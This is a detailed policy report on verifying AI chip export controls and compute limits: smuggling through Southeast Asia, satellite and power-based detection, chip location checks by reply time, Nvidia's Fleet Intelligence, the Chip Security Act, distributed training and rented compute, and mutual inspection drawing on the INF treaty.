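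The permit rule lets Malaysian officials stop a shipment under their own law instead of having to enforce an American one. If the rule had existed in September 2024, Speedmatrix would have needed a permit to send the boxed chips abroad. But smugglers can avoid the permit by declaring the chips as something else, and customs officers would then have to find them. The rule does not help with chips that stay in Malaysia while a foreign customer uses them remotely.

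In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers would also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Officials could compare the two figures. For example, 10,000 H100s need about 12.5 megawatts at full load. If a site reported importing that many but its computers never drew more than 3 megawatts, that would be enough to run only about 2,400 of them at full load. The others might be idle, still in boxes or gone, and an inspector would have a good reason to visit.

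A matching power figure would be less informative, because a data center uses the same amount of electricity whether its customers are Malaysian or Chinese. The disclosures will also be of limited use unless Malaysian officials check some of them on site. If Malaysia shared the figures with BIS, the American officer in Singapore would at least know better which data centers to visit first.

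## What can be verified from outside the site?

Malaysia's disclosure plan relies on data center operators to report honestly. A foreign government can gather other evidence without the operator's help, from satellite images, customs records, and sometimes employees. This evidence can reveal that a large data center exists and roughly how much power it uses, but rarely which chips are inside or who rents them. Software can also check a chip's location if the chip's maker and owner cooperate.

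### Satellite and thermal images

Analysts recognize a large AI site in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment, which stands on the roof or around the building. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling units and fans, then estimate power demand from the number and diameter of the fans and the size of each unit. The images don't show how fast the fans turn, so the power estimate can be off by a factor of two. Permits and company documents provide further evidence. Epoch AI's margin of error for most of its computing-power estimates is smaller, a factor of 1.4.

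Epoch AI's dataset is the best public test of these methods. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 of the largest American sites, and the dataset has since grown to 96 sites with very roughly half of the world's AI compute. In November Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's Horinger data center in China, which foreign inspectors would be unlikely to enter. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the published methodology does not explain in detail how to read the images. A government that wanted to do the same work would therefore need its own image analysts.

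Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones, and think analysts may also confuse data centers with other industrial buildings. Infrared images help a little, because a building full of busy chips may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night, but a bank's data center may do the same. Wasil and colleagues point out that an operator who wants to hide a site can build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

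False alarms increase quickly as sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. At 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s, an AI site could be any of roughly 1,325 to 30,000 data centers. Large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also use power continuously on this scale, and power use observed from outside does not distinguish an AI site from them.

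Suppose 10 of 1,000 large data centers are undeclared AI sites, and a detection method flags 95 percent of those but also 5 percent of the others. It would produce about 60 alarms, about 50 of them false. Among 20,000 smaller sites, the same method would produce about 1,000 false alarms, far more than any inspectorate could follow up with visits.

### Electricity, trade and money

A state can get electricity data from a cooperative power company, from espionage, or from devices that measure activity on the grid. Analysts can then use the energy consumed to make a rough estimate of the computing done. For example, 10,000 H100s and their servers use about 27 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days. An analyst who assumed the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak would estimate twice the actual computing if the chips ran at 20 percent.

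The conversion also assumes that the site was doing AI work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. Smaller training runs are easy to miss. Training BLOOM, an older language model, drew an average of only 150 kilowatts, or about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. An operator who generates power on site can keep a much larger run out of the grid data.

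Customs records are better for finding suspicious countries than for finding individual sites. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire noted that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia ranked third, fourth, fifth and eighth among the world's importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Such high imports can also have an innocent explanation, since companies have built many real data centers in the region.

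Individual shipments are harder to find. C4ADS, an American nonprofit, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that had passed through Southeast Asia and India, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, and some records omitted the weight or insurance, or gave suspiciously round values. At about $30,000 each, the average price in another part of the investigation, the total is about 440 chips. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling to China is the equivalent of 290,000 H100s, so customs data probably show only a small part of the smuggling.

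American authorities have also hidden location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging can reveal a smuggling route, but it can't locate the chips once someone has unpacked them.

Banks can report unusual payments for AI hardware, even when it goes to a small building. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which a bank's report exposed an international bribery scheme and authorities seized over $100 million. Suspicious purchases of AI chips are difficult to identify because honest cloud companies also make very large purchases, and a smuggler can split one purchase among several shell companies.

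### Open sources and insiders

Operators sometimes reveal their hardware by accident. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips through public monitoring pages at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. They included 32 B300s, which require a license to export to China. But The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's warning that the traffic could have passed through China while the chips were elsewhere.

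A published model can also contain evidence of the chips used to make it. Before training, software fills the model with pseudorandom numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on the type of chip that generates them. The researcher Will Depue found traces of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B300, in six models from four Chinese companies. The method also correctly identified the chips for 24 models whose developers had already disclosed their hardware, according to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. But it can't show which country the chips were in, and a Chinese company could have rented Blackwells abroad. It also identifies only the chip that generated the starting values, so a developer who knows about the method could generate them on one type of chip and train the model on another.

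Physical evidence from inside a building can settle questions that observation from outside cannot. Bloomberg reported finding Blackwell servers at a data center in Shanghai, and their manufacturer, Gigabyte, then confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

Employees can report violations at sites of any size, and they can describe what the chips are doing, which satellites cannot show. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. At those rates, an informant would have earned $25 million to $76 million from the $252 million that Applied Materials paid over its exports to China. Baker and colleagues point out that how well such a program works depends on how many people know about a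 violation and how loyal they are.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

A state that knows which chips it is looking for can ask the chips' owners to let it check their location over the internet. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from an AI policy institute, recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. This is much less precise than satellite navigation (GPS), but harder to fake. The check works as follows:

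1. The verifier sets up a trusted server near the chip's declared location. It also obtains a public code that matches a secret key inside the chip.
2. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number, and returns the result.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public code to confirm that the right chip signed the right number.
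5. The server repeats the test and keeps the fastest reply, because network traffic can delay a signal but nothing can make it outrun light.

The verifier then calculates the farthest the chip could be:

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so in 4 milliseconds it can make a round trip of 1,200 kilometers. The chip must therefore be within 600 kilometers of the server. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to 400 kilometers. The 600-kilometer limit is safer, because a cheater might use radio links, which are faster than fiber.

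Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, and light needs more than 17 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shenzhen. The same response time to a server in Taiwan would not rule out mainland China, parts of which are less than 200 kilometers away.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away, or it may be nearby on a busy network or have an operator who is delaying its answers. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near its declared location, but it cannot prove that the chip has left. A fast reply to a server in Hong Kong would be strong evidence that a chip was in or near southern China, but a smuggler could prevent that reply by blocking the server.

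All of this assumes that the secret key exists only inside the chip. If smugglers extracted the key, they could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore that answered promptly while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Without the key, that computer would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal that the chip was farther away. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their prototype did this with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

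Chips also have to be installed and online. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. The method could not have located the boxed chips that American officials saw in Malaysia in 2024.

### What else a chip can certify

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself or its work. Nvidia uses this to check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its basic software. Measurements from the chip, signed with a certificate stored on it, go to an Nvidia service that compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass does not show how the owner uses the chip.

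Attestation of the work itself is much less developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 hardware mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, requiring research, or speculative. It rates cloud companies' usage and billing records as deployable now, but counting operations inside the chip as requiring research. The H100 has counters that could do this, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and software can access them, so a dishonest owner might alter the totals.

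The survey cites an estimate that secure mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip makers began in January 2027, most chips would not have them until some time between mid-2032 and early 2035. The survey concludes that the mechanisms that states would most need to verify a treaty are the least mature. It recommends designs that reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, since no chip is likely to withstand every attack by a powerful state.

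### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service in December 2025 and later released it as Fleet Intelligence. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed at the time that it could identify the country a chip was in, but did not say whether the software would help against smuggling.

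On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Their customers' chips would then be open to location checks during BIS audits. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers itself. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalize those who ignore it.

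A smuggler is unlikely to install the software on stolen chips, so the seller would have to check which of the chips in its sales records report in and ask about any that don't. This is much easier if every sale is recorded in a central chip registry, which IAPS also recommends.

Congress may soon require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, and the Senate added a companion version to its annual defense bill, according to Mondaq (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, that the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed agreed on December 3 to include the measure in the final defense bill.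 Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but the negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote.

The committee's version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and does not mandate reply-time checks. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" on-site audits would also qualify, and that smugglers could prepare for them if the dates were predictable. The requirement applies when chips are exported or transferred abroad, so it appears to leave out those already in foreign data centers unless they move again.

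### Objections and replies

**Back doors.** China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned whether location features could give the United States access to Chinese systems. Nvidia denies that its chips contain tracking hardware, back doors or kill switches that could disable them remotely. Fleet Intelligence can read data but not change a chip's settings, and anyone can inspect the code that customers install. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the bill prohibits kill switches, but the passage it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring them. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, plans a stricter bill next year that would make each advanced chip verify a license before connecting. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to worry about future requirements.

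Monitoring software gives attackers another target. Lava found a serious flaw that let outsiders crash a different Nvidia monitoring tool. Nvidia has since fixed it. Security specialists told TRT World that engineers can build location checks without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data. Publishing the code helps outsiders find mistakes, but operators still have to install the fixes.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports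 Foster's account.

Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare reply-time checks with physical inspections. One of the researchers told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than reply-time checks in any scenario. This result concerns only the location of chips, and inspectors can also examine things that reply times don't reveal, such as customer contracts.

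Lost sales may cost more than the software. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that strict American controls on satellites after 1998 encouraged foreign manufacturers to design satellites without American parts, and that AI chip buyers could likewise turn to Huawei. But some buyers may welcome the checks if they speed up approval. In Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia says the company would gladly adopt the software on those terms.

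Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older H100 and H200 chips, but Nvidia supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. In late 2025, the company was exploring ways to extend its location feature to older models. The gap will shrink as operators replace their chips, but for now the H200s that Nvidia has shipped to China lack attestation support.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little by itself, since a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. As with Megaspeed, inspectors would need customer records to tell which.

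### How outside evidence and visits support each other

Suppose the operator of a data center in Malaysia has declared 8,000 Blackwell chips, and 7,700 of them reply quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur. The inspecting state asks about the other 300, and the operator blames a delayed cooling system. A recent satellite image shows unfinished cooling units, which fits the explanation but does not show where the chips are. Inspectors can take the 300 serial numbers to the site and ask to see those chips, rather than counting all 8,000. If they find 260 in sealed boxes, they still have to trace the other 40.

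The inspectors should also open some of the servers whose chips did reply, because a decoy with an extracted key would have replied too. As in a chip count, a random sample of about 300 chips would probably include a decoy if 1 percent of the chips were decoys. Finding even one would cast doubt on every location check that relied on the same kind of key.

Visits can also improve satellite estimates. Inspectors can read the power meter and the ratings on the cooling units, and analysts can compare these figures with their estimates from images. If the estimates were 20 percent too high at most of the visited sites, analysts could lower their estimates for similar sites that refuse entry.

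The inspectorate should also record what each alarm turned out to be. After 50 visits prompted by power data, it would have a first estimate of how often such alarms are false. Its random visits might also reveal violations that had raised no alarm.

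## How far does inspection reach compute that is mobile, dispersed or rented?

A site visit gives good evidence if the chips stay where the inspectors counted them, the whole job runs in one building, and the company that holds the chips also uses them. The inspectors must also know about every important building and have permission to enter it. If any of these conditions fails, inspectors who make no mistakes may still miss most of the computing that worries their government.

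### Chips that move after the visit

A chip count is certain to be right only on the day inspectors make it. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, yet Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips as allegedly diverted.

Modular data centers let an operator move a whole working cluster. The manufacturer installs the racks, power equipment and cooling in a container or prefabricated room, and a truck or ship carries it to the customer. A cluster of 750 H100s needs about 94 servers, which would fit in a few containers and draw about 0.9 megawatts, not counting cooling. The module still needs electricity and a network connection wherever it goes. A diesel generator supplying that much power burns roughly 6,000 liters of fuel a day, so few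 operators would run a module far from the grid for long.

A module can also leave the country that agreed to inspections. If Malaysia agrees to admit American inspectors but the operator ships the module to Thailand, the agreement does not apply there, although American export rules still cover the chips. The inspecting state should therefore register the module and its chips as well as the address, and require notice of any move and a new check on arrival.

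### Smuggled chips in undeclared sites

Smuggled chips are likely to be in buildings that no register lists. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's AI compute.

Epoch AI estimated the amount of compute smuggled into China in two ways and combined the results. First, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese gray market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), and added an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. This gave about 700,000.

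Both calculations depend heavily on guesses. Nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, so Epoch AI used a range of 10 to 80 percent. Two unproven cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90 percent of the documented total.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method of counting sellers. An analyst at ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents over 2024 and 2025.

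Trade statistics offer a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling, but Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Smuggled chips are hard to find once they are in China. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and a cluster of that size would not stand out in a satellite image. Inspectors have a better chance of catching smuggling by counting chips at the declared buyers who supply the smugglers. This can slow smuggling, but it does not recover chips that have already been smuggled.

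### Training spread over many sites

Inspectors can reconstruct a training run from one site's records only if the whole run took place there. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways a run can be spread across sites. Large companies combine several data centers, as Google has done for Gemini, and communities of smaller contributors can pool their chips over the internet without central control.

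Distance used to make this impractical because chips normally exchange results after every training step, and a step may take only a second or so. Many newer methods build on DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Each site receives a copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for many steps without consulting the others.
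3. Each site works out how its copy has changed and sends only the changes, which newer versions often compress.
4. The system combines the changes, and every site starts the next round from the updated model.

Four papers from 2026 report tests of such methods. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained the largest model over ordinary internet connections. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues used mostly consumer graphics cards and divided the model into seven parts so that no contributor held all of it. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues connected Google's own chips. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* describes a training run on three supercomputers.

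| Run | Model size | Sites | Connection | Cost of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion parameters | Up to 20 contributors at a time, each with at least 8 B200 chips | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | Chips idle about 5.5% of the time |
| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors over 40 days | Hundreds of megabits per second | 37% less efficient than a centralized H100 baseline |
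| Douillard and colleagues | 12 billion | 8 groups of chips in four US regions | Minimum available bandwidth | Almost no loss of speed |
| *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* | Small | 3 supercomputers | Different at each site | 6% communication overhead, and a worse model |

Methods for training AI models on dispersed chips are improving quickly. Training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, left chips idle about 18 percent of the time. Lidin and colleagues cut this to 5.5 percent while training a model seven times as large.

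Idle time can understate the efficiency lost to distributed training, because the model may also learn less from each step. In the supercomputer run, the model reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for centralized training (lower perplexity means better text prediction). Douillard and colleagues found almost no such penalty in separate tests. Their 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 with ordinary training, although it did slightly worse on images. Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, a centrally trained model from 2023, on several benchmarks, but the two models used different training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of distance.

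Inspectors can no longer take a low-bandwidth outside connection as evidence that a site is training a model on its own. Douillard and colleagues simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across two data centers. To keep the chips busy 90 percent of the time, ordinary training needed 104 gigabits per second between the sites, while their method needed 1.7.

Training over the internet still uses far less compute than frontier training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the data. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26, roughly 1,000 times as much. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found a similar gap for earlier models trained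 over the internet. It warns that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on internet training staying far behind.

Covenant-72B also used little hardware. Twenty contributors with eight B200s apiece have 160 chips in total, or about 5.8 million TPP, which is less than half the threshold in the American rule on rented compute. An inspector who visited one contributor might have found a single server. Inspectors of a large company's linked data centers can at least combine the records from each site. But if a run is split evenly among four sites and one is in a country that refuses inspectors, they can check only three-quarters of it.

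### Chips rented from abroad

Counting chips does not reveal who rents them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they used remotely.

Remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported by Business Standard. In the underlying figures, published by the Russian technology site ServerNews, rented compute is equivalent to 1 million H100s out of 4.6 million in 2026, or about 22 percent, and 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027.

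ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, but it has since built a new model of China's compute, so the drop doesn't show that Chinese companies gave up rented chips. Rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

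Customers can come and go within days, so an annual visit shows only who is renting at the time. The American rule on rented compute does not cover data centers inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The Carnegie Endowment notes that BIS has limited tools for regulating these data centers because selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export. It thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries, since Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

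Some rental may be worth allowing because it gives the US government a view of what Chinese technology companies are doing. The Carnegie Endowment suggests this may be one reason Washington left rental unregulated for so long. Rental also lets American cloud companies keep their customers and leaves the government with a threat it can use later. Inspectors may be able to enter a data center in Malaysia that rents out chips, but probably not one in China that runs Huawei chips. DeepSeek already plans to train its next main model on Huawei chips, according to Business Standard. The case for rental is much weaker, though, if nobody inspects the data centers or reads their customer records.

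### State and military sites

Permission to inspect may not cover all the compute that matters, because a host may open its commercial data centers but close those that serve its army or intelligence services. Such sites hold real secrets, and an inspecting state would probably keep foreign inspectors out of its own. Even the IAEA's standard agreements let a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for some military uses, such as submarine reactors.

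The inspecting state can still try to work out the maximum amount of compute it cannot check. Suppose a host has imported 100,000 H100s and says that 20,000 are in closed facilities. If inspectors find the other 80,000 at open sites, the closed facilities can hold at most 20,000 of those chips, plus any that were smuggled in or made domestically.

But 20,000 chips are a lot. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is close to the estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5 cited by Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

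Better software would not make up for the lack of access. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of finished models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A supplier therefore has to decide before delivery whether to refuse chips to closed facilities, limit how many it supplies, or accept the risk.

### What a cluster at the American threshold can do

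The rule on rented compute applies above 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s (758 before rounding). An H100 has a peak 16-bit speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. If 750 of them run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

750 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At this rate, the cluster would need about 390 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The same calculation shows how long the cluster would take to match the training compute of known models. The DeepSeek and GPT figures are those Rahman cites.

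| Training run | FLOP | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 19 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | More than 2 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | About 7 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | More than 50 years |

Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. In that time, this cluster would perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of V3, can at best double an H100's speed and halve these times. Even then, the cluster could not train a frontier model from scratch in a useful time. It could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best open models at the end of 2024. It could also further train a newer model with downloadable weights, which usually takes far less compute.

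Running a finished model takes much less compute than training one. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter the model uses. If a model uses 37 billion parameters per token, 750 H100s at 10 percent of their peak could generate about a million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second. Reading also takes compute, so the actual number of agents would be lower, but even a few thousand could do a lot of research or hacking. A government worried about such uses can't assume that a site too small to train a frontier model is harmless.

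Developers can also use more inference to make up for less training. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or tries many answers. The cluster in the example could perform 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. Ansari compared threshold schemes from the European Union, the United States and Britain, and none of them counts inference.

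More efficient training has a similar effect. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. The same 750 chips could then train it in about 43 days instead of 390. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for AI training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to ServerNews. IFP considers distillation one of the main reasons the gap is so small.

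### Remedies and who bears the cost

Counting linked sites together, as the American rule does, works best if one company owns them all. Katten explains that linked sites include those that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether this covers independent contributors like those who trained Covenant-72B. They needed no direct connections to one another and exchanged updates through a commercial storage service about every 20 minutes.

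The linked-site rule may also burden cloud companies that have done nothing unusual. Many connect their data centers so that one can take over if another fails, and they may need lawyers to work out whether the linked centers count as a single site.

Customer checks by cloud providers address rented compute more directly, because the provider takes the payments and assigns the chips. Ansari points out that checks are easier for training, where a few large customers book chips for long periods. Inference can involve huge numbers of small, automated requests, and a provider cannot investigate the owner behind each one.

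If a company rents 500 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, no provider can see that it has 1,500 in total. A regulator could combine the providers' reports, but the resulting list of large AI customers would be valuable to spies and competitors. The paperwork is hardest for small providers without compliance staff. Honest customers with Chinese parent companies may also lose service because a provider would rather drop them than apply for a license. According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects only about a hundred more license applications a year.

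Nvidia has tried a simpler rule. In November 2026 it told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. If business is measured in chips, a site with 100,000 of them could still rent 49,000 to Chinese customers, about 65 times the American threshold.

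A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from factory to disposal. The seller and buyer would both report each sale, and owners would report when they moved, repaired or scrapped chips. Officials could then see when a buyer had imported chips it couldn't account for, such as the roughly 50,000 that Epoch AI lists as missing in the Megaspeed case.

Inspectors need to check disposal because an owner could report a chip as scrap and then sell it. If a site that would normally replace about 45 chips a year reported replacing 500, inspectors should ask to see the broken ones.

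A registry would miss chips that disappeared before it began and chips from manufacturers that refuse to join, probably including Huawei. It also would not show who rents a chip. Manufacturers could provide the first entry fairly cheaply, but second-hand dealers and small laboratories would have more new work to do. Of these remedies, a registry is probably the best place to start, because chip counts, location checks and searches for missing chips all need a reliable list.

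**Lower thresholds** would cover smaller clusters, but also many more harmless ones. If the United States halved its threshold, a site just below the new threshold would need about 780 days instead of 390 to reach 10^25 FLOP, though it could still run a powerful finished model. The 2025 draft treaty on artificial superintelligence would require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s (two ordinary servers), which would affect many universities and hospitals. Rahman concludes that even this limit would not reliably prevent large distributed runs, and recommends adding memory limits, chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. A government could instead apply a low threshold only to operators with past violations or customers from restricted countries, which would spare most small users.

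Frequent or continuous monitoring shortens the time that missing chips can run unnoticed. If someone removes 750 H100s the day after an annual visit, they could perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP before inspectors return. Monthly location checks would reduce that to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Continuous monitoring of power use or network traffic can also show when a site's workload changes between visits.

Monitoring does not help with smuggled chips or closed military sites. Operators have to install and maintain the equipment, and customers worried about their secrets may move to a provider that doesn't use it. A reasonable rule would require continuous monitoring only at the largest training sites and monthly location checks elsewhere, with an extra check whenever a module moves.

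## Could rivals inspect each other without an international body?

American officials can get into a Malaysian data center because its owner wants American chips. That bargain hardly works between the United States and China. The United States already refuses to sell China its best AI chips, so it cannot threaten to cut them off, and Chinese companies are ordering few of the chips they may buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the low orders to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If so, the United States could still offer better chips in return for access, but it would give up part of its lead. China also has leverage. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which electronics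 makers need, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Each government also has reason to see the other's inspectors as spies. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract the capabilities of American models, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The head of China's spy agency has described Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure.

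Access would have to be mutual. If American inspectors work in Shenzhen, Chinese inspectors will expect to work in California. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

Equal numbers of visits would give unequal coverage. Suppose each side may make 18 inspections a year, as under New START, and that China has 20 large AI sites and the United States has 60. American inspectors could visit 90 percent of the Chinese sites, while Chinese inspectors could visit 30 percent of the American ones. China would probably ask for quotas proportional to the number of sites, which would mean three Chinese inspections in the United States for every American inspection in China.

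### The INF precedent

Washington and Moscow agreed to inspect each other without an international body in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. They gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory legally made a longer-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20, so the Americans had to check what was in the missile canisters as well as count them.

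The treaty also allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or up to 185 in all. Inspectors named the site only after they had landed in the country.

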